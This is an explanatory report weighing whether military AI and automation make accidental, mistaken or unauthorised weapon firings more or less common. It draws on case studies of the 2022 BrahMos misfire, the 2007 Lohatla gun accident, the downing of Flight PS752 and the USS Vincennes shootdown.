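# Does AI make accidental and unauthorised military firing more or less common?

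## What counts as a firing incident, and the two opposing claims

A firing incident is any firing of a weapon that was accidental, mistaken, unauthorised or unlawful. Armed forces have used software to help commanders make decisions since the 1970s, and some weapons can find and attack targets by themselves. In the past decade, armed forces have begun using artificial intelligence (AI) in both kinds of system. Some people expect this to make firing incidents less common, because machines do not panic, tire or seek revenge. Others expect machines to add errors of their own, especially where people supervise them weakly. The two sides disagree partly over facts that governments have not published and partly because they count different things.

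### Four kinds of incident

In an accidental launch, a weapon fires without anyone deciding to fire it, as when a missile leaves its launcher while a technician is testing it. In a mistaken engagement, someone or something decides to fire but has misidentified the target. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a case in Kabul in August 2021, when the US military mistook an aid worker's car for a vehicle carrying explosives and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A mistaken engagement that hits one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire, which military reports also call fratricide.

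Unauthorised firing is firing by a person or system without the permission the rules require. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, found a pattern of it in Afghanistan. Aircraft came to the aid of troops under fire, as the rules on self-defence allowed, but sometimes kept attacking after the danger had passed, without the approval an ordinary strike needed. Unlawful firing breaks the laws of war, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner.

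These kinds can overlap. Hathaway and Khan point out that several international courts have held that recklessness can count as criminal intent, so a strike that a government calls a mistake may still be a war crime. In 2015 a US gunship killed 42 staff and patients at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military disciplined sixteen service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Legal commentators widely criticised that conclusion.

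Distinguishing the kinds of incident is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A better safety catch prevents accidental launches but doesn't stop a crew that has decided to fire. Precision guidance puts the bomb where the crew aimed it, but Lewis and Ilachinski note that this doesn't help civilians whom the crew has misidentified as a target. Requiring a second officer's approval might prevent an aircraft crew from going beyond its permission to fire in self-defence, but two officers watching the same ambiguous video may well make the same mistake. Better target identification wouldn't stop a soldier bent on revenge, because he already knows whom he is shooting.

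The Pentagon's term does not obviously cover all four. Its policy on autonomy in weapons is about unintended engagements, defined as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target (quoted in Scharre 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). A massacre that the shooter intended seems to fall outside that definition. If so, a count of unintended engagements would leave out the crimes that machines are supposed not to commit.

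### Who can stop the shot

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, sorts automated systems by what a person can do while the system runs. With a person in the loop, a weapon fires only if that person approves the engagement. With a person on the loop, it fires by itself unless that person stops it. With people out of the loop, no one can approve or stop the engagement after release. States have not agreed on these working labels as legal categories, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

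Scharre argues that safety depends on how long a failure lasts before somebody corrects it and how much damage the weapon can do in the meantime. He compares two anti-radar weapons that could share the same sensor and the same flaw. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew has already picked out. The Harpy, a drone that circles over a wide area and crashes into any enemy radar it detects, can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its crew may have no way to recall it. The Harpy therefore has far more chances to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles and no human in the loop could keep hitting wrong targets until its missiles ran out.

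Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that a weapon will avoid the wrong target either. The operator may learn of a fault only from the first wrong hit, and can then only prevent a second. A supervisor on the loop needs time to notice a problem, understand it and act. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car at speed in dense traffic, where an inattentive passenger who can grab the wheel has "merely the illusion of control".

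An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, shared by the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and criticise it as very broad. It covers missile interceptors and even landmines. It also covers weapons with a supervisor on the loop, because the supervisor can stop them but does not have to approve their attacks.

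A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide whether to fire. Its typical danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can lead an officer who is formally in the loop to approve whatever target the system displays. The "last mile" guidance that Russian and Ukrainian drones now routinely use falls between decision support and an autonomous weapon. The operator designates a target and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

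### Written rules and learned patterns

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another, and that people should say which system they mean. The same advice applies to how engineers build the software. In rule-based automation, they write the conditions themselves, such as the speed and path that mark an object as a missile. In machine learning, they give the software many examples and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers fit, so nobody writes the rule it uses to tell a tank from a bus.

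Much of the best-documented evidence about automated weapons concerns older, rule-based systems, but some of it also applies to newer ones. Both kinds of software can surprise their makers. Scharre mentions eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. Both kinds also run as identical copies, so a flaw in one weapon is probably present in every weapon of that type. And both leave a person monitoring a machine that is usually right. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, judged people "very poor" at such monitoring.

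The causes of error in rule-based systems apply less well to machine learning. When a rule-based system fails, engineers can look for the faulty rule and rewrite it, but a neural network, the usual product of machine learning today, may contain no such rule. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which networks that were generally about as good as people at naming objects also labelled images resembling static or wavy lines as animals, with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems, but they still depend on the examples they learn from. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute whom Brookings also quotes, argued that a battlefield will always vary more than the data developers use to build and check a system. The legal and policy site Just Security gives the example of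 Maven, targeting software that the Pentagon designed to counter car bombs. Systems of that sort in Afghanistan searched surveillance video for activity that resembled past attacks. It is unclear how well such patterns would fit another war against another enemy.

The record of older systems may also make newer ones look more dangerous than they are. Scharre acknowledges that more sophisticated software can take account of more variables than a short list of rules can, and cope with more situations. A failure in a rule-based system is a reason to test a learned system for the same weakness, but it does not show whether the learned system has it.

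### The two claims

The case for automation begins with how people behave under fire. Frightened soldiers shoot too soon, tired ones misread a screen or press the wrong key, and angry ones take revenge. A machine can wait before firing because it has no life to protect. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, applies this argument to self-defence. Troops who shoot back at once when attacked have less time for precautions, which puts civilians at greater risk. A robot that scouts ahead can reduce the need for such hasty fire. Acoustic sensors can trace a gunshot to its source in less than a second, which makes return fire less likely to hit the wrong house.

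Lewis and Ilachinski also propose software that alerts the crew when someone new walks into the target area, when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they had been following, or when they have missed a red cross on a building. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) observes that an autonomous system, unlike a soldier, cannot choose to commit a crime. He assumed that general AI, a machine with the full range of human abilities, was far off, and that assumption looks less safe now than it did in 2018. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has gone further and argued that armed robots could reduce civilian casualties.

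The bombing of the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam supports the American paper. US aircraft attacked the bridge with hundreds of sorties over seven years, then destroyed it with a handful of laser-guided bombs. This is good evidence that guidance helps a crew hit what it aims at, but most of the present dispute is about choosing the right target, which is a separate skill.

The case against AI is that it may fail in unfamiliar situations. An automated system does what its program specifies, whether or not this suits the situation. Scharre accepts that such a system may do better than people in the conditions its designers foresaw, but expects it to fail badly outside them, where a person might have used common sense. Enemies will try to create those conditions on purpose, by hacking or by feeding false signals to the sensors. Speed makes the problem worse, because the damage may be done before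 a supervisor can intervene. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 had a similar worry about software that proposes targets.

A flaw in one program can also make thousands of weapons fail in the same way. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which a single flaw makes a whole fleet of weapons attack its own side. He grants that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control, but he objects to how much damage follows when they do fail.

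### Rates, totals and the human baseline

Comparing people with machines requires an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Exposure is the number of chances to err, such as shots, sorties or aircraft observed. For civilian harm, Lewis and Ilachinski divide the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes.

An error rate depends heavily on what counts as a chance for error. Brookings reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the American Patriot air-defence batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the batteries had observed every sortie and mistaken one in ten thousand for a missile, their error rate would look excellent, but they would have misidentified about four friendly aircraft, compared with nine real attacks.

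A machine's rate of firing incidents means little without a human baseline, the rate for people doing the same task in the same conditions. Lewis's standard is whether the machine poses less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. He does not require it to be perfect, since soldiers are not. Matching the conditions is difficult because a machine may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner but be very bad at telling an insurgent from a householder who keeps a gun for self-defence.

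The human baseline also changes over time. In Afghanistan, after analysts studied incidents from 2009, commanders issued new guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. Comparing a new machine with soldiers before such a reform would make the machine look relatively safer than it is.

The expected number of incidents is the error rate multiplied by the exposure (here, the number of strikes), so even a fair comparison of rates does not settle how many incidents there will be. A force that makes 100 strikes with a 2% error rate would expect to hit the wrong target twice. If software halves the rate to 1% but also lets the force make 1,000 strikes, it would expect to hit the wrong target ten times, five times as many as before. Both sides can then be right, one that the rate has fallen and the other that the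 total has risen. The total falls only if the rate drops by a larger factor than the exposure grows.

Exposure is growing in at least one war. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, Hindustan Times reports. If all of those were extra strikes, the error rate would have to fall by nine-tenths to keep the number of errors level. Pilots would presumably have steered some of them by hand otherwise, so exposure has grown by less than that. Accuracy can also reduce exposure, as it did at Thanh Hoa, where a few bombs achieved as much as hundreds of sorties.

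The timing of errors also matters, and an average does not show it. If ten errors are spread over a year, a force has nine chances to find the cause before the next one, but it has none if one faulty program makes all ten in a minute.

Few of these quantities are available to the public. The most obvious reason is secrecy. Wood and colleagues say they had to rely on educated guesswork for some military systems. Azmat Khan, the journalist who wrote with Hathaway, requested 1,390 US assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. She obtained most of them over about three years, and only by suing the Pentagon. Public counts of strikes are also incomplete. Small Wars Journal reports 26,227 American air strikes in Afghanistan from 2014 to 2021, and notes that the public database for 2016 lacked at least 456. Well-documented incidents with automated weapons are also rare, and with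 so few cases, an apparent doubling may be due to chance.

Investigators also disagree about causes. Misidentification played a part in 4% of the civilian harm cases that the US military accepted as credible, Hathaway and Khan report, but was a major factor at 17% of the sites that New York Times reporters visited. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence who expects AI to do better, pointed in 2021 to an analysis of Afghanistan that attributed about half of the American-caused civilian casualties it examined to misidentification, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. The figures come from different wars, and Work's is a share of casualties, while the others are shares of incidents. None of them is a human baseline, because each gives only the share of harm that came from misidentification and omits the number of strikes in which people identified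 the target correctly.

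## Accidental and unauthorised launches: the BrahMos missile, the Lohatla gun and Flight PS752

Some firing incidents start with a fault or mistake that comes before anyone tries to identify a target. In 2022 an Indian air force unit left its missiles connected to their launcher, and one of them flew into Pakistan. In 2007 a part broke inside a South African anti-aircraft gun, which then fired on the soldiers beside it. In 2020 an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down an airliner, probably after setting up its radar facing the wrong way. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in any of these incidents. They still matter to the case for automation, because armed forces had ways of preventing such accidents long before AI, and new software is worth adding only if it works better than those methods.

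### Interlocks, two-person rules and release codes

An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action until a condition is met. The one in a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens. On a weapon, it might be a switch that keeps the firing circuit disconnected while the launcher is on the road, or a steel stop that prevents a gun from turning towards its own side. An interlock works whether or not anyone is paying attention. But it guards only against the dangers its designer anticipated, its parts wear out, and crews sometimes remove one that gets in their way.

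A two-person rule requires two people to act before a weapon can fire. In the launch centres of American Minuteman nuclear missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one officer to reach both. The rule protects against one person's slip or bad intentions, but not against a shared mistake. A second person who only sits there while the first one fires adds no protection.

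A coded release lock stops a weapon from firing until somebody enters a code, which a higher headquarters usually holds. Many American nuclear weapons have such locks, known as permissive action links. Without a lock, a crew that lacks permission to fire can still physically do so. But a lock also stops a crew that is cut off from headquarters from shooting at a real attacker. That risk may be acceptable for a nuclear weapon, but it is much harder to accept for an air-defence crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile.

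### The BrahMos missile

On 9 March 2022 a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, came down near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu. It killed nobody but damaged some civilian property, according to Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*. Two days later India's defence ministry said "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the launch. In August the government dismissed three air force officers it held primarily responsible, Janes (2022) reported.

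One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, a repost of an Economic Times report, summarises the air force's reply of March 2024, which gives the findings of its court of inquiry after hearing 16 witnesses. A convoy was about to take the launcher on the road for an inspection. The convoy commander failed to make sure that the crew had disconnected the "combat connectors", which joined the missiles to a junction box. The launcher's commander then committed what the inquiry called an "unsafe act of launching", and the combat crew, who knew that the connectors were still attached, did not intervene.

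This is hard to reconcile with a technical malfunction, and the reply, as reported, doesn't mention any broken part. The attached connectors may explain why the missile could receive a launch command, but somebody still had to send one, and the reply doesn't explain what the launcher's commander thought was happening. The launch was accidental if the commander believed it was a drill and unauthorised if the commander knew the missile would leave the launcher, though the government has always called it an accident. A researcher logging the case in March 2022 would have recorded a machine failure, then had to change the entry to human error by August.

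Sharma disputes the air force's version. He alleged that an air commodore and a squadron leader overrode on-screen safety pop-ups and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon, and said he was in no position to prevent the launch. The air force called that last claim "completely false", saying he was inside the launcher and saw what the operations officer was doing. It also denied that the air commodore was responsible for the unit's operations. In October 2024 Sharma was still complaining of "blatant gaps and ambiguities", according to the headline of The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

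No court martial tested either version. The government dismissed the officers under the "President's pleasure" clause, which the air force had not used for 23 years, arguing that ordinary dismissal proceedings would expose secrets. Pakistan rejected India's attempt to close the matter and called for a joint investigation. A government lawyer told the High Court in 2023 that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

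If Sharma is right about the pop-ups, the launcher's software was already warning of the danger and people overrode it. They might have overridden a more sophisticated warning from an AI system too. A simple device that blocked the launch would have been more useful. A cheap sensor can detect whether a plug is in its socket, and a relay could keep the truck from driving off, or the launch circuit from closing, until the crew had pulled the plugs. A true two-person rule would also have helped if the other officers had doubts, because one of them would have had to turn a key. As it was, the crew's silence was apparently enough to let the launch go ahead. A release code held at headquarters would have stopped the missile whatever the crew believed.

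Relying on software to block launches could make accidental or unauthorised ones more likely. A missile with its connectors unplugged cannot receive a launch command through them, whatever the computer does. If crews came to trust a program and left the connectors plugged in, a bug or an intruder could send that command.

The vehicle's official name is the Mobile Autonomous Launcher, which could mislead anyone searching for accidents with autonomous weapons. "Autonomous" here means that the truck carries its own power, communications and fire control, so it can operate away from the rest of its battery. The term does not mean that it uses AI or picks its own targets.

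### The Lohatla gun

The South African accident is better established in the literature on killer robots, but it belongs there less than its reputation suggests. Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) reported that a computerised gun had jammed and then "opened fire uncontrollably", spraying hundreds of shells. Time described robotic cannons that could find targets and reload themselves.

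The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a different account four days after the accident, in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). On 12 October 2007, at the army's training centre at Lohatla, eight twin-barrelled 35mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at ground targets up to two kilometres away. Each gun had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the moving barrels within set boundaries, and a manual mode, in which the crew aimed the gun and clamped it in position. All eight were in manual mode, he said. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells along the line of guns. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

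By Lekota's account, the crew had already resumed firing and the gun fired in the wrong direction, so it was not searching for a target. Lohatla is therefore an awkward example of an accidental launch, since people had decided to fire, though not at their colleagues.

Accounts differ even on the basic numbers. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) says the burst lasted an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. A barrel of this type fires about nine shells a second, so it would take roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20 shells and could fire at most one or two in an eighth of a second.

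In January 2008 a board of inquiry under a retired general blamed a mechanical failure. A lever on the gun selected hand or motor drive, and the link between that lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, had broken. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on such a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police investigated separately, and Engelbrecht reports that both inquiries ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

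There was some reason to suspect the software. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns in the 1990s, told ITWeb within days of the accident that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, but it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned against putting this model under fully automatic control. His recollection is a reason to worry about the gun's electric mode, but the gun was in manual mode when it killed people.

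The published summaries of the mechanical finding do not explain what force turned the gun or why the clamp failed to hold it. If a motor turned it, part of the automatic aiming machinery was involved, even without a software error. Young also rejected the finding that nobody had been negligent. He believed that the crew had been firing without end-stops, which keep a gun within a permitted arc by physically blocking it and cutting its electrical and hydraulic power. The army did not publish the full report. Under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, an opposition politician was still demanding its release and asking why the gun's fixed safety pins had not limited where it could fire, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*.

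People still repeated the older story after the inquiry. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025) open with Lohatla, citing press coverage from 2007. They write that people believed the cause was a software error, though the incident "also suggested a mechanical failure", and they draw a lesson about autonomous weapons "regardless of the cause". But the lesson depends on the cause. A broken link in a gearbox is evidence about maintenance and gun design, and shows very little about machines that select targets.

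An AI camera system might have prevented the deaths by recognising soldiers in front of the barrels and cutting the firing circuit, if it reacted within a fraction of a second and worked through smoke and vibration. A steel end-stop would have protected the soldiers without having to detect them. Routine inspection also had a good chance of finding the fault, since about a fifth of the guns had sheared pins. Software that predicts breakdowns from maintenance records might have helped find it, but would have lacked the most useful record, that of a failure abroad which the manufacturer did not disclose.

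In electric mode, a software error could also cause this kind of accident. The crew does not clamp the barrels in that mode, and computed boundaries limit their movement instead. If those boundaries were wrong, a gun with no mechanical fault could swing towards the guns beside it. Keeping the end-stops in place would protect against a software fault as well as a broken pin.

### Flight PS752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then waited for the United States to retaliate. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that defends the Iranian regime, positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but the international airport stayed open. Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner bound for Kyiv, took off at 6:12 a.m., and within minutes a Guard Corps unit fired two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died.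 Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane, then admitted that their forces had shot it down and blamed human error.

Iran's investigators described a chain of mistakes. The crew had moved the launcher without realigning its direction system, so objects appeared on the operator's screen about 105 degrees from their true direction. The operator saw a target and reported it to his command, but nobody answered, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). He judged it a threat, and a Guard Corps general said that he had mistaken it for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. He fired without the explicit order that procedure required. On this account the shooting was both a mistaken engagement and an unauthorised firing.

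Iran's interim report of July 2020, *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation*, put the misalignment at 107 degrees, which is consistent with its other figures. The operator saw a target to his south-west, at a compass bearing of 250 degrees, on a course of 52 degrees, which would bring it roughly towards him from the direction of Iraq. Subtracting 107 degrees from both figures puts the target to his south-east, where the airport was, and has it flying north-west, as PS752 was. This supports the misalignment explanation but doesn't prove it, since anyone inventing a misalignment could have done the same calculation.

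Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had two organisations examine Iran's account. In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021), speaking for the country's Transportation Safety Board, called the scenario plausible but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran's final report did not explain how the misalignment occurred, what training the operator had or why his communications failed. Iran's investigators had treated military activity as outside their remit, but the board disagreed.

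In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a separate Canadian government forensic team agreed that the operator probably misaligned the system and misidentified the plane, and knew of nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval. But the team concluded that his command should have caught the misalignment. Nine other flights had left the airport that day before PS752, eight of them after Iran's missile attack. On a misaligned screen, they too would have seemed to come from the south-west. Iran's own rules required the operator to ask his command about each of them, so the command very likely had many chances to notice the fault during the roughly six hours that the unit was probably operating.

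Iran said the unit moved at 4:54 a.m. and stayed on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off. The Canadian team found this doubtful on a night of such high alert, and noted that four airliners had left in that time. It was also sceptical about the communications failure. A disruption should have affected other missile operators, and Iran had not indicated that it did, according to the team's chapter on command failures, reproduced in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded command system was a possible cause.

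The argument from earlier flights is an inference that assumes the operator, who broke the rules at the end, had followed them until then. It is weaker if the unit really was on standby. The team also relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and its government was seeking compensation from Iran. Other evidence supports the team's case against the command. Iran's military knew where it had put the launchers, and airlines did not. The military rated the risk to flights leaving Tehran as low, and the authorities did not warn airlines. The only precaution that applied to PS752 was that the military had to approve its departure, so somebody in the armed forces should have known that an airliner was about to appear, but that information never reached the operator. Iran could also have learned from its own loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down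 in 1988.

A check on the launcher's alignment would have stopped the sequence of errors at its start, and it wouldn't have needed AI. A second heading sensor, such as a compass or a pair of satellite-navigation antennas, could have exposed an error as large as 105 degrees, and an interlock could have blocked firing until the two readings agreed. A second crew member could also have exposed the error by checking the radar against an object in a known position.

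Comparing the radar track with civil flight data seems better suited to AI, but a simple version could have backfired. Software that looked for an airliner where the misaligned radar placed the target would have found none, because PS752 was somewhere else. The operator might have read "no matching flight" as confirmation that the target was a missile. Better software would have compared whole patterns of movement, and might have detected that successive departures on the radar matched civil flights rotated by the same angle. A simple interlock could not do this, and it is probably the strongest argument for AI in any of the three incidents. The software would still have needed a working data link, or its own receiver for the signals in which airliners broadcast their identity and position.

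A release code would have enforced the rule that the operator broke, because without an answer from command he would have had no code and could not have fired. But if the target had been a real cruise missile, the unit could not have defended itself, and commanders who expect an attack may hand out codes in advance for that reason. Iran could more simply have closed the airspace over Tehran for the night, leaving almost no airliners for an operator to mistake for a missile.

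Software that relied on civil flight data would create new sources of error. An enemy could falsify the data to disguise a missile as an airliner, or to stop the software from recognising a real airliner. Connecting the launcher directly to such data can also leave people less time to intervene when something unexpected happens, a problem that *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) calls tight coupling. The same work considers error-free software unrealistic outside extremely narrow applications.

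Software also needs upkeep. In 1991 an American Patriot air-defence system failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) traces the failure to an error in the system's internal timekeeping. The error grew as the system ran, and after eight hours it had already reached a fifth of the range gate, the window in which the radar looked for its target. Programmers had written a fix, but it did not reach the unit in time. An automatic alignment check in Tehran would have needed similar upkeep, and the force responsible for it had apparently left a launcher misaligned for hours.

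## Crews who misjudged what they saw: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The operator who shot down Flight PS752 probably had a radar that showed the airliner in the wrong place. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down another airliner, although their radar was tracking it correctly. In 2024 the crew of a similar ship, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American jets after some of the ship's identification equipment had failed. Both were mistaken engagements in which the captain decided to fire. Supporters of automation can cite Vincennes as a case of people misreading accurate data. Gettysburg supports their argument less well, because a machine with the same faulty data might have fired too.

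### What Aegis does

Both cruisers carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a long-range radar to computers and missiles. It can track many aircraft at once, guide missiles to them and share their positions with other ships. The computers give each contact a track number. A sailor who selects a track can read its height, speed and course on a small screen. Senior officers also have large screens that show a map of the area, but in 1988 these could not show an aircraft's height as it changed.

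Aegis also collects replies from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which the ship sends a coded query and a device on the aircraft answers. In 1988 a Mode II reply meant that the aircraft was military. Both civil and military aircraft could answer in Mode III, so a Mode III reply didn't prove that an aircraft was harmless.

Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and its operators could not tell from the radar whether a contact was as big as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identification was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis also has a setting that lets it fire without a person approving each shot, but people decided to fire in both of these incidents. The Navy has treated that setting more cautiously than the Army treated the equivalent on its Patriot batteries.

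### Seven minutes in the Gulf

Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq, and her crew had reasons to expect an attack. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with airliners, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July 1988 an Iranian gunboat fired near Vincennes's helicopter. According to the Navy historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, Captain William Rogers pursued Iranian gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders. By 06:43 GMT his ship was in a gun battle.

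In the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team reconstructed the next few minutes from the ship's data tapes, logs and testimony. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Vincennes detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and heading towards the ship. A sailor labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", which was standard procedure. Another looked for it in the airline schedule and didn't find it. Cox attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the late departure.

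At about 06:50 the sailor in charge of identification announced a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply almost certainly came from a different aircraft. His IFF equipment queried a small area that he had to move by hand to follow the target, and he had left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. When a colleague queried the airliner again, he got only a Mode III reply, but by then somebody had labelled the airliner an F-14 on the large screen.

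One of the ship's guns then jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment onto the floor. At 06:51 Rogers's air-defence adviser told the regional commander that Vincennes would fire on the aircraft at a range of 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, but said to warn the aircraft first. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

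Cox counts ten radio warnings, seven on the military distress frequency and three on the international one. The ship sent none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with those controllers to monitor the distress channel.

The aircraft passed the 20-mile mark at about 06:52, and Rogers held fire, partly because his crew had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. Over the next two minutes sailors reported that it was descending and speeding up. When it was about ten miles away he turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

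The ship's tapes and the message that her crew sent afterwards describe very different aircraft:

| | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet at launch, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Mode II (military) code | None | 1100 |
| Mode III code | 6760 | 6675 |

Crowe first gave the public the crew's version, which was that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. All of this was wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Without the tapes, the crew's version might still be the official account.

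Some of the errors in the table probably arose after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty found was a real reading from 33 seconds after the impact, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. This can't explain every report of a descent, because several sailors had reported one before Rogers fired.

### Stress or the wrong track number

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why people had reported the opposite of what their screens showed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a story unconsciously fits new evidence to it. The main source of the reports was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the senior officers informed over an internal voice circuit. Once he believed the aircraft was an F-14, he seems to have expected it to dive. He also thought the officer running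 the air-defence team was weak and took the lead himself, and by the end he was shouting.

Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking them, though the correct height was on the screen in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and relied on him.

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the distance to the aircraft, and others may have mistaken the falling numbers for its altitude. Or he may have confused the two figures on his screen. The U.S. Department of Defense never settled which happened. Crowe called the misreading of altitude by far the most puzzling mistake of the day.

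The rival explanation is that track numbers were confused. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked it as 4131. The ships shared data, and their computers matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131. They then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, when Rogers asked for an update on 4474, his crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet but not of the airliner.

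In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the ship's data with what witnesses remembered. She concluded that the figures supported Rogers's view that a second aircraft and a changed track number had caused the confusion, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. She had interviewed Rogers, who had an obvious interest in this explanation, but her statistics came from the public record. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper written more than five years after the shooting, also explores swapped track numbers as a possible cause.

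The tapes give this theory some support. At about 06:52 somebody on Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was then flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a track "crossover" because the computers never attached the number 4131 to two aircraft at once, but a sailor could still have looked up the old number.

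The theory is weaker on the last and most important reports. The coordinator remembered giving heights together with ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, which he could not have read from the American jet's data because the jet was 110 miles away to the south-east. Track 4474 also disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the sailor had looked at it. If Crowe's timing is right, that was before or at about the time the decisive reports of a descent began. A mix-up over track numbers may well explain the wrong speed and the first talk of a descent, which then made the coordinator readier to believe in a dive. The two explanations are compatible, although their supporters have usually presented them as rivals.

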